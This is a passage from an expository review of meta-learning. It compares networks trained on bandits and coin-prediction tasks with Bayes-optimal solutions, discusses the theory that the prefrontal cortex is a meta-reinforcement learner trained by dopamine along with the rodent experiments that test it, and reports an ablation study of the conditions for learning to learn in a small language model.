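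Ortega and colleagues call learning a Bayes-optimal policy "far more challenging" than learning Thompson sampling. The value of an exploratory pull depends on how well the agent will use the result, and its ability to do so keeps changing as it learns. This difficulty may explain why Duan and colleagues' network fell short of the Gittins index over 500 pulls.

### One continuous stream

In every case so far, an experimenter draws the tasks and clears the agent's memory between them. Ortega and colleagues argue that learning to learn can also arise from one continuous stream of data from a single source, as long as the agent's memory is finite. They add that designers can't easily control what an agent learns to learn this way.

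If a memory has finitely many states and the stream never ends, at least one state must recur infinitely often. If we cut the stream each time the memory returns to that state, every piece begins with the same memory, as if it had been reset, but the source may be in a different hidden condition each time. That condition acts as the task. For example, the memory of a network reading an endless weather record might return to the same state at the start of a wet spell and at the start of a dry one, and the network's forecasts would improve if it could tell from the first few days which had begun. An algorithm that updates the weights on a long window of the stream is in effect training on many lifetimes with different tasks.

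The first step is sound, because a memory with finitely many states must eventually repeat one. But a memory of just 100 on–off units has about 10³⁰ states, so the first exact repeat might come long after any real training run had ended. A practical version would have to rely on the memory returning to roughly similar states, and on the weights changing slowly enough for "the same state" to keep its meaning.

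The pieces also may not contain anything worth learning. If the source only alternates between 0 and 1, every piece may be identical. If the memory never changes, it returns to the same state at every step, so each piece is a single observation. The pieces must still differ in the ways the two-arm example required. The argument therefore shows that a single stream can contain what learning to learn requires, but not that it usually will or that training will use it.

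Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki (2024), in *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, tested something close to this by training a transformer on one long sequence of images of handwritten characters. The sequence was divided into tasks of 1,000 images, each with a new labelling, and the labels changed abruptly between tasks without any signal to the network. The network did poorly on roughly the first 20 tasks, but after about 30 it needed only a few examples of each new labelling, and it kept improving until at least the hundredth task.

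The network usually didn't learn to use recent examples without replay, which means training again on earlier stretches of the stream. Bornschein and colleagues explain that replay forces a single set of weights to work at many points in the stream at once. This resembles sampling many tasks, and the researchers had also assembled the stream from separate tasks.

Their other stream, 37 million photographs in chronological order, had no such boundaries. The network had to predict where each photograph was taken. A transformer with access to recent photographs and their locations averaged 59% correct, compared with 19% for one without this access, and it did fairly well even without replay. Part of the gain may come from reusing a recent location, since neighbouring photographs are often related.

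### Comparing networks with exact solutions

The theory describes an ideal network. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested how close real networks come to this ideal on 14 families of tasks for which they could compute a reference solution.

| Type of task | Families | What the reference solution has to remember |
| --- | --- | --- |
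| Predict coin tosses | 3 | Number of heads and of tails |
| Predict rolls of a three-sided die | 3 | Count for each side |
| Predict exponentially distributed values, such as waiting times | 2 | Number of values and their sum |
| Predict noisy measurements around an unknown mean | 2 | Number of measurements and their average |
| Two-armed bandit, rewards of 0 or 1 | 2 | Wins and losses on each arm |
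| Two-armed bandit, rewards that vary around a mean | 2 | Number of pulls and average reward of each arm |

Families of the same type differed in their priors. For example, one family of coins contained mostly coins that favour one side. Each lifetime lasted 20 steps. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten LSTM networks per family from different random starting weights. For the bandits, they used the Gittins index as the reference, which is very good but not provably optimal in games of finite length.

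The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the reference solutions. In the examples Mikulik and colleagues plotted, the match continued up to step 30, ten steps beyond anything in training. The ten runs in each family differed early on and then converged on the same behaviour. Networks without recurrence, which received only a short window of recent observations, did much worse. A longer window nearly closed the gap in some families but not in others.

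To compare the internal workings, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. A state machine has a set of states and rules that give the output and the next state for each input. The coin lattice and a network with frozen weights are both state machines. One machine simulates another if every state of the second can be translated into a state of the first so that both then respond identically to all further inputs. If each simulates the other, the two are computationally equivalent.

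They gave the network and the reference solution the same inputs and reduced the network's memory (64 numbers for prediction, 512 for bandits) to the few dimensions that the reference solution needs. They then trained a small translator network to convert one machine's states into the other's, and tested it on new sequences with two measures. State dissimilarity is the distance between the translated states and the real ones. Output dissimilarity is how much the behaviour changes when the second machine continues from a translated state.

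The reference solutions simulated the trained networks very well, with low dissimilarity on both scores, but the networks simulated the reference solutions less reliably. Mikulik and colleagues suspect this is because the networks store more information than the task requires. For example, the sequences HTH and THH lead to the same state in the coin lattice but may lead to different states in a network, and a translator cannot map the single lattice state to both network states.

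The procedure itself may account for some of the mismatch. A translated state lacks the dimensions that were dropped, so the procedure filled them in with average values before putting the state into a network. Those dimensions contained between 3% and 12% of the variation in the trained networks' memory, and some of that variation may affect the output.

### What untrained networks reveal about the test

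A more serious weakness is that when Mikulik and colleagues translated network states into reference states, untrained networks often had about the same state dissimilarity as trained ones. They attribute this to a reservoir effect, in which a large recurrent network with random weights tends to end up in a different state after every different history. Its memory is then like a complete list of past tosses, which a flexible translator can count. A good score may therefore show only that the network has kept the information.

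Output dissimilarity separates trained networks from untrained ones. But if the translated state is accurate, this score mostly repeats the earlier finding that the trained networks and the reference solutions give the same outputs. The stronger claim, that they compute in the same way, depends on whether the networks can simulate the reference solutions, and the results on that were mixed.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with RL² agents on a wider range of tasks. These included bandits whose payoffs change over time and the Tiger task, in which an agent can give up some reward to listen for a tiger before choosing between two doors. The untrained networks also had good state scores in the direction that only requires reading information out of the network. After training,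 the recurrent layer's states still differed from the Bayesian ones in the other direction, even where the agents earned nearly the best possible reward.

One remedy is to use a less flexible translator. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* used only linear maps to look for belief states, the posterior probabilities of a source's hidden states.

In that 2025 paper, LSTMs, two other recurrent designs and transformers all had essentially the same arrangement of belief states after training, but networks with random weights did not. Training therefore organises the memory, at least for networks that learn to predict the next symbol.

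Another remedy is to change the memory and see whether the predictions change. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models long strings of letters from 40 artificial sources, 30 of them newly designed. Each source moved randomly between hidden states. Linear maps recovered the belief state from the models' internal activity, explaining 83% to 99% of its variation at the best layer. When the researchers overwrote that part of the activity with an unrelated belief, predictions became much worse, while comparable edits that kept the correct belief did little harm. So the models use the belief state to make their predictions.

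The match is still far from perfect. The researchers had chosen sources that the models could predict well, and predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle. For the model they studied most closely, final accuracy was typically similar to that of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues found that the model's internal activity often contained better predictions than its output.

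Networks can also reach the same result in different ways. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained transformers and recurrent networks to predict random walks towards a target on a grid. Both reached the Bayes-optimal loss. The transformers extracted the sufficient statistic in their first attention block and computed the prediction in later layers, while the recurrent networks had no separate stage for extracting the statistic.

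### Coins that change without warning

The theory assumes that some setting of the weights produces the optimal behaviour, that training finds that setting, and that the test tasks come from the training distribution.

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* that a predictor without memory, however large, can't in general match the mixture. They then tested networks with memory on a harder problem, predicting sequences of 256 tosses in which the coin changed at hidden moments. After six heads and then three tails, for example, a predictor has to weigh the possibility of a new coin against the possibility that the same coin landed tails three times by chance. The theory still applies if the whole sequence, including the moments of change, counts as one "task", but the exact solution has to average over all the places where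 the coin might have changed. This can be done efficiently only for certain patterns of change, so the researchers used two of those.

On one pattern, every run of every network design matched the exact solution almost perfectly. Training on the other pattern was less dependable. The best run of each design still came close to the exact solution, though the plain recurrent network had a slightly larger error, and a typical run could be noticeably worse than the best.

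*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first assumption for a related problem, in which the relationship between two quantities changes once at an unknown point. It proves that a transformer can approximate the Bayesian average over possible change points as closely as desired. The transformer in the proof keeps running totals, subtracts them to isolate the data after each candidate change point, and weights the resulting predictions by how well each candidate fits. It needs more attention heads when there are more candidates. The proof sets the transformer's weights by hand, so it doesn't show that training would find them, but transformers that Dudley and colleagues trained on sequences of 30 examples closely tracked the Bayesian average.

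### When training falls short or the tasks are new

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) measured the gap between a transformer and the exact Bayesian predictor, and found that it depends partly on the number and length of the training sequences. With enough sequences of sufficient length, the gap was below 0.01.

Training by reward can fail on a task that looks simple. Kuo and colleagues used the eleven-armed bandit that the agent of Wang and colleagues had solved, but without the separate input for each possible reward. An RL² agent learned to pull the informative arm first but didn't consistently use the information it gave. A second agent, with an added component that learned to predict the next observation and reward, found the optimal policy. It chose its actions from that component's summary of the past. The agent with this component also succeeded where the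 RL² agent failed in the hardest version of the Tiger task. This suggests that reward alone can be too weak a signal for learning what to remember, even when a network of similar size can represent the solution.

The third assumption can fail in two ways. The exact Bayesian solution may itself be wrong for the new tasks, or the network may stop approximating it. Genewein and colleagues saw both. When they tested networks on a new pattern of coin changes, those trained on one of the patterns made almost the same errors as the exact method for that pattern, because they had learned its assumptions. On sequences of up to 4,096 tosses, 16 times as long as in training, the networks did increasingly worse than the exact method, though none broke down completely and the LSTMs did best.

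The earlier coin, which landed HHT, shows how much a prior can matter. If all biases are equally likely, the chance of another head is 0.6. If the coin comes from a bag with equal numbers of coins that land heads 80% and 20% of the time, the chance is 0.68, because HHT makes an 80% coin four times as likely as a 20% coin. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained LSTMs and transformers on coins of every bias, then tried to adapt them to the bag with two kinds of coin without changing their weights. They searched for the best short prefix to place before the tosses, including prefixes made of arbitrary numbers instead of heads and tails.

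A prefix could make the networks optimal for a single known coin, but no prefix made them optimal for the two-coin bag. A network first trained on coins of all biases becomes more confident in one value as evidence accumulates, and it can't leave exactly two values open. Training all the weights further did solve the two-coin problem.

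## The prefrontal cortex as a learner trained by dopamine

The conditions that produced inner learning in artificial networks also hold, at least roughly, for animals. Brains keep information in ongoing activity, rewards slowly change their synapses (the connections between neurons), and an animal meets many versions of the same few problems. In 2018, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and six colleagues at DeepMind based a theory of the brain on this resemblance in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They proposed that dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain neurons release in bursts, drives the outer learning. The inner learning, in their theory, happens in the activity of the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer.

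### What the standard view of dopamine left unexplained

Dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is larger than the animal expected and less when it is smaller. Neuroscientists therefore interpret their signal as a reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Here r is the reward the animal has just received, V is the total reward it expects from a situation onward, and γ makes later rewards count for less. If an animal expects half a drop of juice, gets a whole one and expects nothing further, the error is +0.5. On the standard view, this signal changes synapses in the striatum, a brain structure that helps select actions. A positive error makes the last action more likely the next time the animal is in that situation. The actor-critic method used in the 2016 experiments adjusts a network's weights with the same kind of error.

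Some findings did not fit this picture well. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex encode recent choices and rewards, combine them into an estimate of each option's value, and use that estimate to choose. This looks like a complete reinforcement-learning algorithm, but it runs on neural activity instead of synaptic change. It was unclear why a brain would have both this algorithm and one that works by changing synapses.

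One proposal was that dopamine handles model-free learning, which tracks how much reward each action has brought, while the prefrontal cortex handles model-based learning, which uses knowledge of what leads to what. But dopamine signals were found to reflect knowledge of a task's structure, which a purely model-free system shouldn't have. Timing was also a problem, because animals change their choices within seconds, but Wang's group knew of no evidence that a rise in dopamine lasting less than a minute significantly affects the strength of synapses.

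### Three premises and what follows from them

The theory rests on three premises, all of which other researchers had proposed before:

1. The prefrontal cortex, together with the parts of the striatum and thalamus to which it connects, forms a recurrent network. It receives perceptions along with information about recent actions and rewards, and it outputs actions and estimates of value.
2. Dopamine carries a prediction error that adjusts the synapses in this network by model-free learning.
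3. The animal faces a series of related tasks instead of a single one.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson argue that these conditions are together sufficient for a second learning algorithm to form in the network's activity. In their account, dopamine shapes a circuit over many tasks, and that circuit then corrects the animal's preference after each trial by itself. In the standard view, dopamine has to make those corrections.

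They tested this idea in six simulations, mostly using the 48-unit LSTM and actor-critic training from the 2016 bandit experiments, and froze the weights before every test. They looked for the qualitative patterns seen in animals and people, and did not tune the networks to fit the data. Each simulation used networks trained on a version of the experiment it modeled, so no single network did all six. The simulations can therefore show that the three premises are enough to produce a result, but other mechanisms might produce it too.

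### Tracking value, and how fast value changes

The first simulation modeled an experiment in which monkeys chose between two targets on a screen. In the simulation, a target became more likely to give a reward the longer the agent went without choosing it. The probability of reward was 1 − (1 − p)^(n+1), where p is the target's baseline and n is the number of trials since the agent last chose it. Suppose the baselines are 0.4 and 0.1. If the agent chooses the first target four times in a row, the second target's probability of reward rises to 0.41, slightly above the first target's 0.4. A good strategy therefore occasionally chooses the target with the lower baseline. Monkeys divide their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards they have received from each target, and so did the networks, even with baselines they had not been trained on.

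Single units in the network encoded the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two, and the current value of a choice, as neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex do. This is weaker evidence than the behaviour, because the network receives the last action and reward as inputs, and Mikulik and colleagues found that even untrained recurrent networks keep a usable record of their past inputs.

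The second simulation was about learning rates. In the simplest model of learning from reward, the learning rate is the fraction of the difference between the actual and expected reward that goes into the new estimate. If an option's estimated value is 0.8 and it gives no reward, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 0.72 and a rate of 0.5 lowers it to 0.4. The lower rate is better when rewards are stable, because one miss is probably bad luck. When rewards change often, a miss may mean the other option is now better, so the higher rate is more useful.

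Behrens and colleagues had shown that people learn faster in volatile periods, when payoff probabilities keep changing, than in stable ones. Activity in the cingulate cortex, which Wang's group count as prefrontal, followed an estimate of the volatility. In the simulation, the better option paid 75% of the time for 100 trials in the stable period, while in the volatile period the two options swapped payoff probabilities of 80% and 20% every 25 trials. The trained network also learned faster in volatile periods, and 37% of its units tracked the volatility. When the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked it most strongly, the network's learning rate fell, so those units helped to control the rate.

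Wang and colleagues had seen the same adjustment in 2016, in a bandit task whose payoffs changed slowly in some lifetimes and quickly in others. Their network had lower regret than a learner with a fixed learning rate of 0.5, the best fixed rate for those tasks.

In the 2018 simulation, the outer algorithm's learning rate was 0.00005, far below the inner rates that described the network's choices. These rates are only loosely comparable, because the outer rate scales changes in weights and the inner rate scales changes in an estimate of reward. But the weights did not change during the test, so the outer algorithm cannot have produced the adjustment, and nobody had built in a mechanism for it.

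### Dopamine signals for values the animal has only inferred

In an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, a monkey had to look at a target that appeared on the left or right of a display. Only one side gave juice at any time, and the sides occasionally swapped. After the left target stopped giving juice, the monkey's dopamine neurons responded strongly to the right target the first time it appeared following the swap. If the signal depended only on what had followed the right target in the past, the response should still have been weak.

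The third simulation reproduced this effect because the prediction error includes an estimate of value, which in this theory comes from the recurrent network. Training on many swaps teaches the network that a failure on one side means a reward on the other, so its estimate for the right target rises at once, and the prediction error changes with it.

The match was not exact. The monkeys' dopamine neurons responded less strongly to an inferred change than to one the animal had experienced, while the network's responses to the two were about equal.

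The result also doesn't depend on how the brain learned to make the inference. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* (2018) describes mice that were trained extensively with two reward sizes and then given sizes in between. Their dopamine responses did not simply grow with reward size. A model could account for this pattern by calculating prediction errors from the animal's beliefs about which hidden state it is in. Any system that supplies such beliefs to the dopamine neurons would be enough to produce the pattern, whether or not dopamine had trained that system.

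### The two-step task

Daw and colleagues designed the two-step task to distinguish model-free from model-based learning. In the 2018 version, the agent first chooses action A1 or A2. A1 leads to state S1 on 80% of trials and to S2 on the other 20%, and A2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other state gives one 10% of the time, and on each trial there is a 2.5% chance that these reward probabilities switch.

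Suppose an agent that doesn't know which state is better chooses A1, lands in S2 by the rare route, and gets a reward. A model-free learner repeats A1, because a reward followed it. A model-based learner switches to A2, because the reward came from S2 and A2 is the usual way to get there.

The second learner is right. After this reward, the probability that S2 is the better state is 0.9. The same arithmetic as for the bag with two kinds of coin gives a chance of another reward of 0.82 in S2 and 0.18 in S1. Ignoring the small chance of a switch, A2 leads to reward with probability 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.69, and A1 with probability 0.31. An agent that uses model-based learning can therefore be recognized because it changes its first choice when a reward follows a rare transition.

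People and rats typically show this sign, and so did the networks in the 2016 and 2018 versions, even though the algorithm that trained them was model-free and never represented which action leads to which state. The transition probabilities were the same in every lifetime, and only the better state varied. Across thousands of lifetimes, weights that make the network switch after a rare transition leads to reward get more reward than weights that make it stay, so training favors them. The outer algorithm still reinforces whatever has led to reward, which here is a way of responding to the past few trials.

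The network's prediction errors were also model-based. A planning algorithm's prediction errors accounted for 89% of their variation, and those of a model-free algorithm made practically no separate contribution. The behaviour of people in Daw and colleagues' brain-imaging study, by contrast, was not purely model-based.

#### Does the network plan?

Wang and colleagues warned in 2016 that an agent can show this sign without looking ahead to where its actions will lead. They cited work by Akam and colleagues that describes two ways this can happen. The agent can infer which state is currently better and follow a fixed habit for each case, such as "when S2 is good, choose A2". Or it can treat the last outcome as a cue, so that "reward in S2" triggers A2 directly.

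The 2018 paper's supplementary analysis ruled out the cue strategy, which earned less than the network and fitted its choices less well. The analysis couldn't rule out the habit, because an agent that inferred the better state earned about as much as one that planned with full knowledge of the task, and both fitted the network's choices equally well.

The researchers therefore built a task that was hard to solve by habit. A network moved around a fixed map of 32 states, with two possible moves from each. Every lifetime had a new arrangement of rewards. One state was worth +5, ten were worth +1 and the remaining 21 were worth −1. The network received the arrangement, had five steps to process it, and then made five moves. There were more than a billion possible arrangements, far too many to practise. On new arrangements, the network came close to the best possible score and beat an agent that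 always took the shortest path to the largest reward. Its estimate of future reward also improved during the five steps before it could move.

So model-free training can produce something like planning. This doesn't show that the network planned in the two-step task, where a habit was enough. The map task also left out most of what the two-step task requires, since the network could see the rewards and had nothing to learn by trial and error.

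### Harlow's monkeys, and how often the simulation worked

Harlow gave a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered food. The objects changed places at random between trials, but the food was always under the same one. After six trials, Harlow replaced both objects with new ones. Monkeys were slow at first, but after a few hundred pairs they needed only one trial to learn which object had the food. If the first object they picked had food under it, they stayed with it, and otherwise they switched to the other one.

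Wang and colleagues adapted Harlow's task to a simulated screen, where photographs replaced the objects and the agent had to steer its gaze. Like Harlow's monkeys, successful networks guessed on the first trial and almost always chose correctly afterwards, even though their weights were frozen and they had never seen the photographs before. In a 2018 control experiment, the unrewarded picture was new on every trial, and the network did equally well.

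Many networks did not reach the top level of performance. In 2016, the researchers trained networks from 100 random starting points with the best settings they had found. Two stacked LSTMs reached that level in 43% of runs, and a single LSTM in 26%. In 2018, 14 of 50 networks reached it, and the published learning curves average only those 14.

Much of the difficulty lay outside the learning problem itself, because the networks also had to learn to recognise pictures, keep facing the screen and look at a cross before each trial. They scored nothing for much of their early training, and progress after that was uneven. The successful networks took between 1,500 and 82,760 lifetimes, with a median of 4,875, to get from just above chance to the top level. These figures are a poor guide to the relative speed of brains and networks, because a monkey comes to the experiment with working vision and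 years of experience with objects. The claim that the three premises are "sufficient" also needs qualifying, because the premises held in all 50 runs but the effect appeared in only 14.

### Dopamine as information

In the first five simulations, the network received the reward as an input. In an animal, the taste of juice could provide that information, but so could dopamine. Dopamine would then have two roles, as a training signal that slowly changes synapses and as a message to the network about the latest result.

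The sixth simulation explored this using an experiment by Stopper and colleagues. Rats chose between a safe lever that always gave a small reward and a risky lever that sometimes gave a large one. They chose the risky lever less often when the researchers blocked dopamine as a large reward arrived, and more often when the researchers triggered dopamine after that lever gave no reward. The usual interpretation is that the altered dopamine changed the rats' synapses.

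Wang and Kurth-Nelson fed the prediction error, instead of the reward, to the part of their network that chooses actions, then raised or lowered that input at the same moments as in the rat experiment. The network's preferences shifted in the same directions as the rats' did, although its weights were frozen. The rats' behavior is therefore compatible with dopamine acting only as an input to the network, at least over a few trials.

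### What the theory predicts

The paper makes two testable predictions. If dopamine trains the prefrontal network, then disrupting dopamine signals while an animal first learns a task should hinder the development of model-based behaviour. If dopamine neurons get information about the task from the prefrontal network, then inactivating that network should remove the model-based part of their signal. The theory also implies that a short burst of dopamine should not change prefrontal synapses fast enough to affect the next choice.

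### Freezing synapses in mice

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, came close to running the frozen-weights test in mice. Thirsty mice licked one of two spouts for water. On each trial, one spout was more likely to receive a drop (probability 0.6 against 0.1, or 0.525 against 0.175), and the better spout changed every 60 to 80 trials without a signal. A drop stayed in place until the mouse collected it. Over weeks of training, the mice learned to use recent rewards to follow the better spout. Their improvement across sessions corresponds to outer learning, and their adjustment within a session to inner learning.

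The researchers made neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes, produce a molecule that blocks the enzyme CaMKII under blue light. Synapses need CaMKII for lasting increases in strength. The light stops new strengthening but leaves earlier changes in place, so it roughly freezes the weights. In separate tests, the neurons kept firing normally.

Five mice received the light for three seconds after every choice throughout 30 training sessions. They did as well as five control mice in the first five sessions and then fell behind, because they were slower to learn to use past rewards. Five other mice trained normally until they were experts, and the researchers then switched the light on in every other session. The light made no detectable difference, and the experts still followed the better spout from trial to trial.

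The cells' activity was necessary for this skill. In other expert mice, Hattori's team silenced the orbitofrontal cortex before the choice on about 13% of trials. On those trials the mice largely stopped using past rewards and fell back on a habitual preference for one side.

The theory predicts this pattern, since it holds that synaptic change in the prefrontal cortex matters while the skill is forming and activity matters once the skill exists. But with only five expert mice, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The test was also narrower than freezing a whole network, because the light doesn't block short-lived synaptic changes that don't involve CaMKII, and synapses elsewhere could still change. The standard view also predicts that expert mice would be unaffected, because it places the trial-by-trial changes in the striatum, which the light did not reach.

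The silenced mice also recovered quickly, using past rewards again on the trials that followed. If activity in the orbitofrontal cortex were the only record of those rewards, silencing it should have erased that record, as wiping a recurrent network's memory does. Either the silencing was incomplete or other regions also store the record. Hattori and colleagues think other areas probably help maintain the values.

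For comparison, they trained artificial networks with simple recurrent units on the same task and updated the weights only between sessions. The networks learned that a spout left unchosen becomes more likely to hold a drop, and they learned to alternate, which the mice never did. In both the mice and the networks, signals for the value of the chosen side and for the total value of the two sides grew stronger over training. The signal for the difference in value between the sides, which should drive the choice most directly, grew stronger only in the networks.

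### Changing dopamine in mice

*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) reports an experiment that did manipulate dopamine, unlike the one on the orbitofrontal cortex. The researchers trained mice on a two-step task in which a left or right poke usually led to one of two reward ports, up or down. In most blocks of trials, one port gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. The 18 mice in the main behavioural analysis completed 181,323 trials.

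First, dopamine recordings confirmed the inferred-value effect. If the up port had just delivered a reward, the dopamine response was lower when the down port lit up on the next trial. The mice evidently took a reward at one port as a sign that the other was less likely to deliver one.

The researchers then used light to activate dopamine neurons on a quarter of trials in seven mice. When they did this just after the left or right choice, the mice were slightly more likely to repeat it. Stimulation when the mouse learned the outcome had no significant effect on the next choice, even though natural dopamine responses are largest at that moment. The data were about 20 times more likely if this stimulation did not affect the next choice than if it acted like a reward. Inhibiting dopamine neurons at the outcome in seven other mice gave a similar result, with a ratio of about 16. The light was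 clearly working, because mice would poke a port just to get the stimulation, and they started the next trial sooner after stimulation at the outcome.

Rewards themselves strongly influenced the next choice in these mice, so their influence did not act through dopamine. This finding is hard to reconcile with the standard view, in which the dopamine response to an outcome updates the values that guide the next choice. It fits the 2018 theory's central claim that trained animals adapt through activity in a network that has already learned the task.

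The result counts against the theory's sixth simulation, though. If dopamine carried information about the latest reward to the network, a false dopamine signal at the outcome should have misled it. The small effect of stimulation after the first choice raises a different problem, because it suggests that dopamine can alter behaviour by the next trial.

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues propose a model that explains both findings. A recurrent network represents the cortex, and a feedforward network represents the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. Dopamine trains only the basal ganglia network. The cortical network learns to predict the next observation, which requires it to keep track of the port that is currently better. The basal ganglia network receives this information and learns which action to take.

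In this model, a burst of dopamine strengthens the action the mouse has just taken in that situation. A burst after the first choice strengthens the left or right poke, so the mouse is more likely to repeat it. A burst at the outcome strengthens the poke into the lit reward port, which doesn't affect whether the mouse goes left or right next time. The same rule could explain the results from Stopper and colleagues' rats, because their rewards came straight after the lever press, so dopamine would strengthen that press.

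In both theories, slow synaptic change shapes a recurrent network whose activity then adapts quickly. The mouse model also ran with fixed weights when the researchers examined its ordinary behaviour. The theories differ on what trains the recurrent network. Results from artificial agents give some support to training by prediction. Kuo and colleagues' agent, which learned to predict its next observation and reward, solved bandit and Tiger tasks on which an agent trained by reward alone failed.

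### Recordings while animals learn

Recordings from the prefrontal cortex throughout training show more directly what the slow process builds. In *The geometry of context-dependent biased decisions during learning*, Nogueira, Esteki and colleagues (2026) recorded large groups of neurons in monkeys that judged the direction of motion while the rewards alternately favoured leftward and rightward answers. Early in training, the monkeys took many trials to adjust after each switch, but once trained they adjusted after a single unexpected outcome. Harlow saw the same change in behaviour, but here the researchers could also examine how the neurons represented the current rule.

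In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (2026), Sun, Comrie and colleagues gave rats a harder problem. The rats foraged among places where food ran out as they ate it and returned over time, so the place where a rat had just found food was not necessarily the best place to go next. The researchers recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex while the rats learned this rule. Patterns of activity that were present before the rats mastered the rule changed gradually during learning. Afterwards, the activity moved towards the state predicted by the rule before the rat saw the outcome, and outcomes changed the estimated values in line with the rule. The same patterns appeared under different task conditions.

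The second change is stronger evidence for the theory. It means that experience altered how the network learned from a reward, which distinguishes learning to learn from learning a better choice. But these recordings can't show what caused the change, because the researchers observed the prefrontal cortex during training without blocking its plasticity or its dopamine supply.

Similar activity in brains and trained networks is even weaker evidence, because many different mechanisms can produce it. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex and recurrent neural networks* compares monkeys' prefrontal activity with networks trained on the same reversal task. According to the journal's assessment, the findings partly agree with one proposed mechanism, in which a continuous line of stable states stores an estimate, but the evidence is incomplete because of how the researchers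 trained and analysed the networks.

### An experiment that could separate the theories

The mouse experiments distinguish between fast and slow roles for dopamine better than they distinguish between the two accounts of how the cortex is trained.

| Intervention | Dopamine updates values after each trial | Dopamine trains the recurrent cortex | Prediction trains the recurrent cortex | Result in mice |
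| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block lasting plasticity in an expert's orbitofrontal cortex | No effect, if the changes are in the striatum | No effect | No effect | No detectable effect |
| Alter dopamine at the outcome in an expert | Next choice shifts | No effect, if the network learns of rewards in another way | No effect | No detectable effect in the two-step task |
| Block dopamine during first training | Animal fails to learn which actions pay | Cortex fails to learn to track the hidden state | Cortex tracks the hidden state, but the animal fails to act on it | Neither mouse study tried this |

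The last intervention is the 2018 paper's first prediction, but behaviour alone would not distinguish the three accounts, because all of them predict that the animal will perform badly without dopamine. The researchers would have to record from the cortex and check whether its activity tracked the better port even though the animal's choices did not. Inactivating the prefrontal cortex, the paper's other proposal, would not separate the two recurrent accounts either, because in both the dopamine neurons depend on the cortex for information about the task.

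The answer may also be a mixture. Animals learn which events follow which without any reward, and according to the 2018 paper's supplementary material, mechanisms of this kind could work alongside training by dopamine. A brain might also use activity alone to follow familiar changes but still rely on small, fast synaptic changes to associate a reward with an object it has never seen. The results from the expert mice don't rule this out, because those mice were adjusting to changes in a task they had practised for weeks, whereas Harlow's monkeys faced new objects every six trials. Testing this would require blocking plasticity in an animal that had already mastered Harlow's task, then showing it a new pair of objects.

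## Which conditions are needed: an experiment that removes them one by one

The conditions for learning to learn are easier to separate in an artificial agent than in an animal, because researchers can remove one and keep the rest. Rentschler and Roberts did this with Llama 3.2 3B, an open language model with about three billion parameters. They trained it on bandit tasks and small gridworlds with no bonus for exploring. They then repeated the training with shorter lifetimes, with less memory, or without credit for rewards in later attempts.

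### How the experiment worked

The model's input was a running record of actions, observations and rewards, from which it estimated how much reward would follow each action. Rentschler and Roberts trained the model by Q-learning, which moves each estimate towards the reward received after the action plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. To save computation, they adjusted only a small set of weights added to the original network. In the tests, the agent took the action with the highest estimate.

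Each condition had its own setting. After every attempt, the task changed with probability 1/n, so a lifetime lasted n attempts on average. The length of the context window, measured in tokens (the units in which the model reads its input), set how far back the agent could remember. A discount factor set how much weight later attempts received. At 0.9, a reward ten attempts away counted for about 35% of its value, and at 0 it counted for nothing.

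The bandits had three arms that gave a reward of 0 or 1, and each attempt was a single pull. The gridworld was a version of Frozen Lake, in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The reward for reaching the goal in t steps was 1/t, so shorter routes gave larger rewards. All scores are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches an agent that already knows the task.

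### Shorter lifetimes

The bandit comparison included Thompson sampling and ε-greedy, a simple method that usually pulls the best arm so far and occasionally a random one.

| Average attempts in a lifetime | ε-greedy, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Trained agent, bandit | Trained agent, gridworld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
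| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

Rentschler and Roberts say the fall to about zero confirms that exploration needs tasks that repeat. In the bandit, though, no agent could have scored above zero in the last row except by luck, because every pull was the first on a new set of arms. The row shows that exploring no longer raised the score, but it can't show whether the agent had also stopped learning how to explore. A better test would give the agent trained on single pulls 30 pulls on the same set of arms.

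The middle rows are more informative about what the agent learned in training. Its lead over Thompson sampling grows from 0.09 with 30 pulls to 0.23 with three, probably because Thompson sampling ignores how many pulls remain.

### Less memory

| Context window (tokens) | Bandit | Gridworld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
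| 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

The bandit agent still did about as well as ε-greedy with 64 tokens, but fell to chance with 32. A single attempt takes many more tokens in the gridworld, so the gridworld agent had already lost most of its score at 256.

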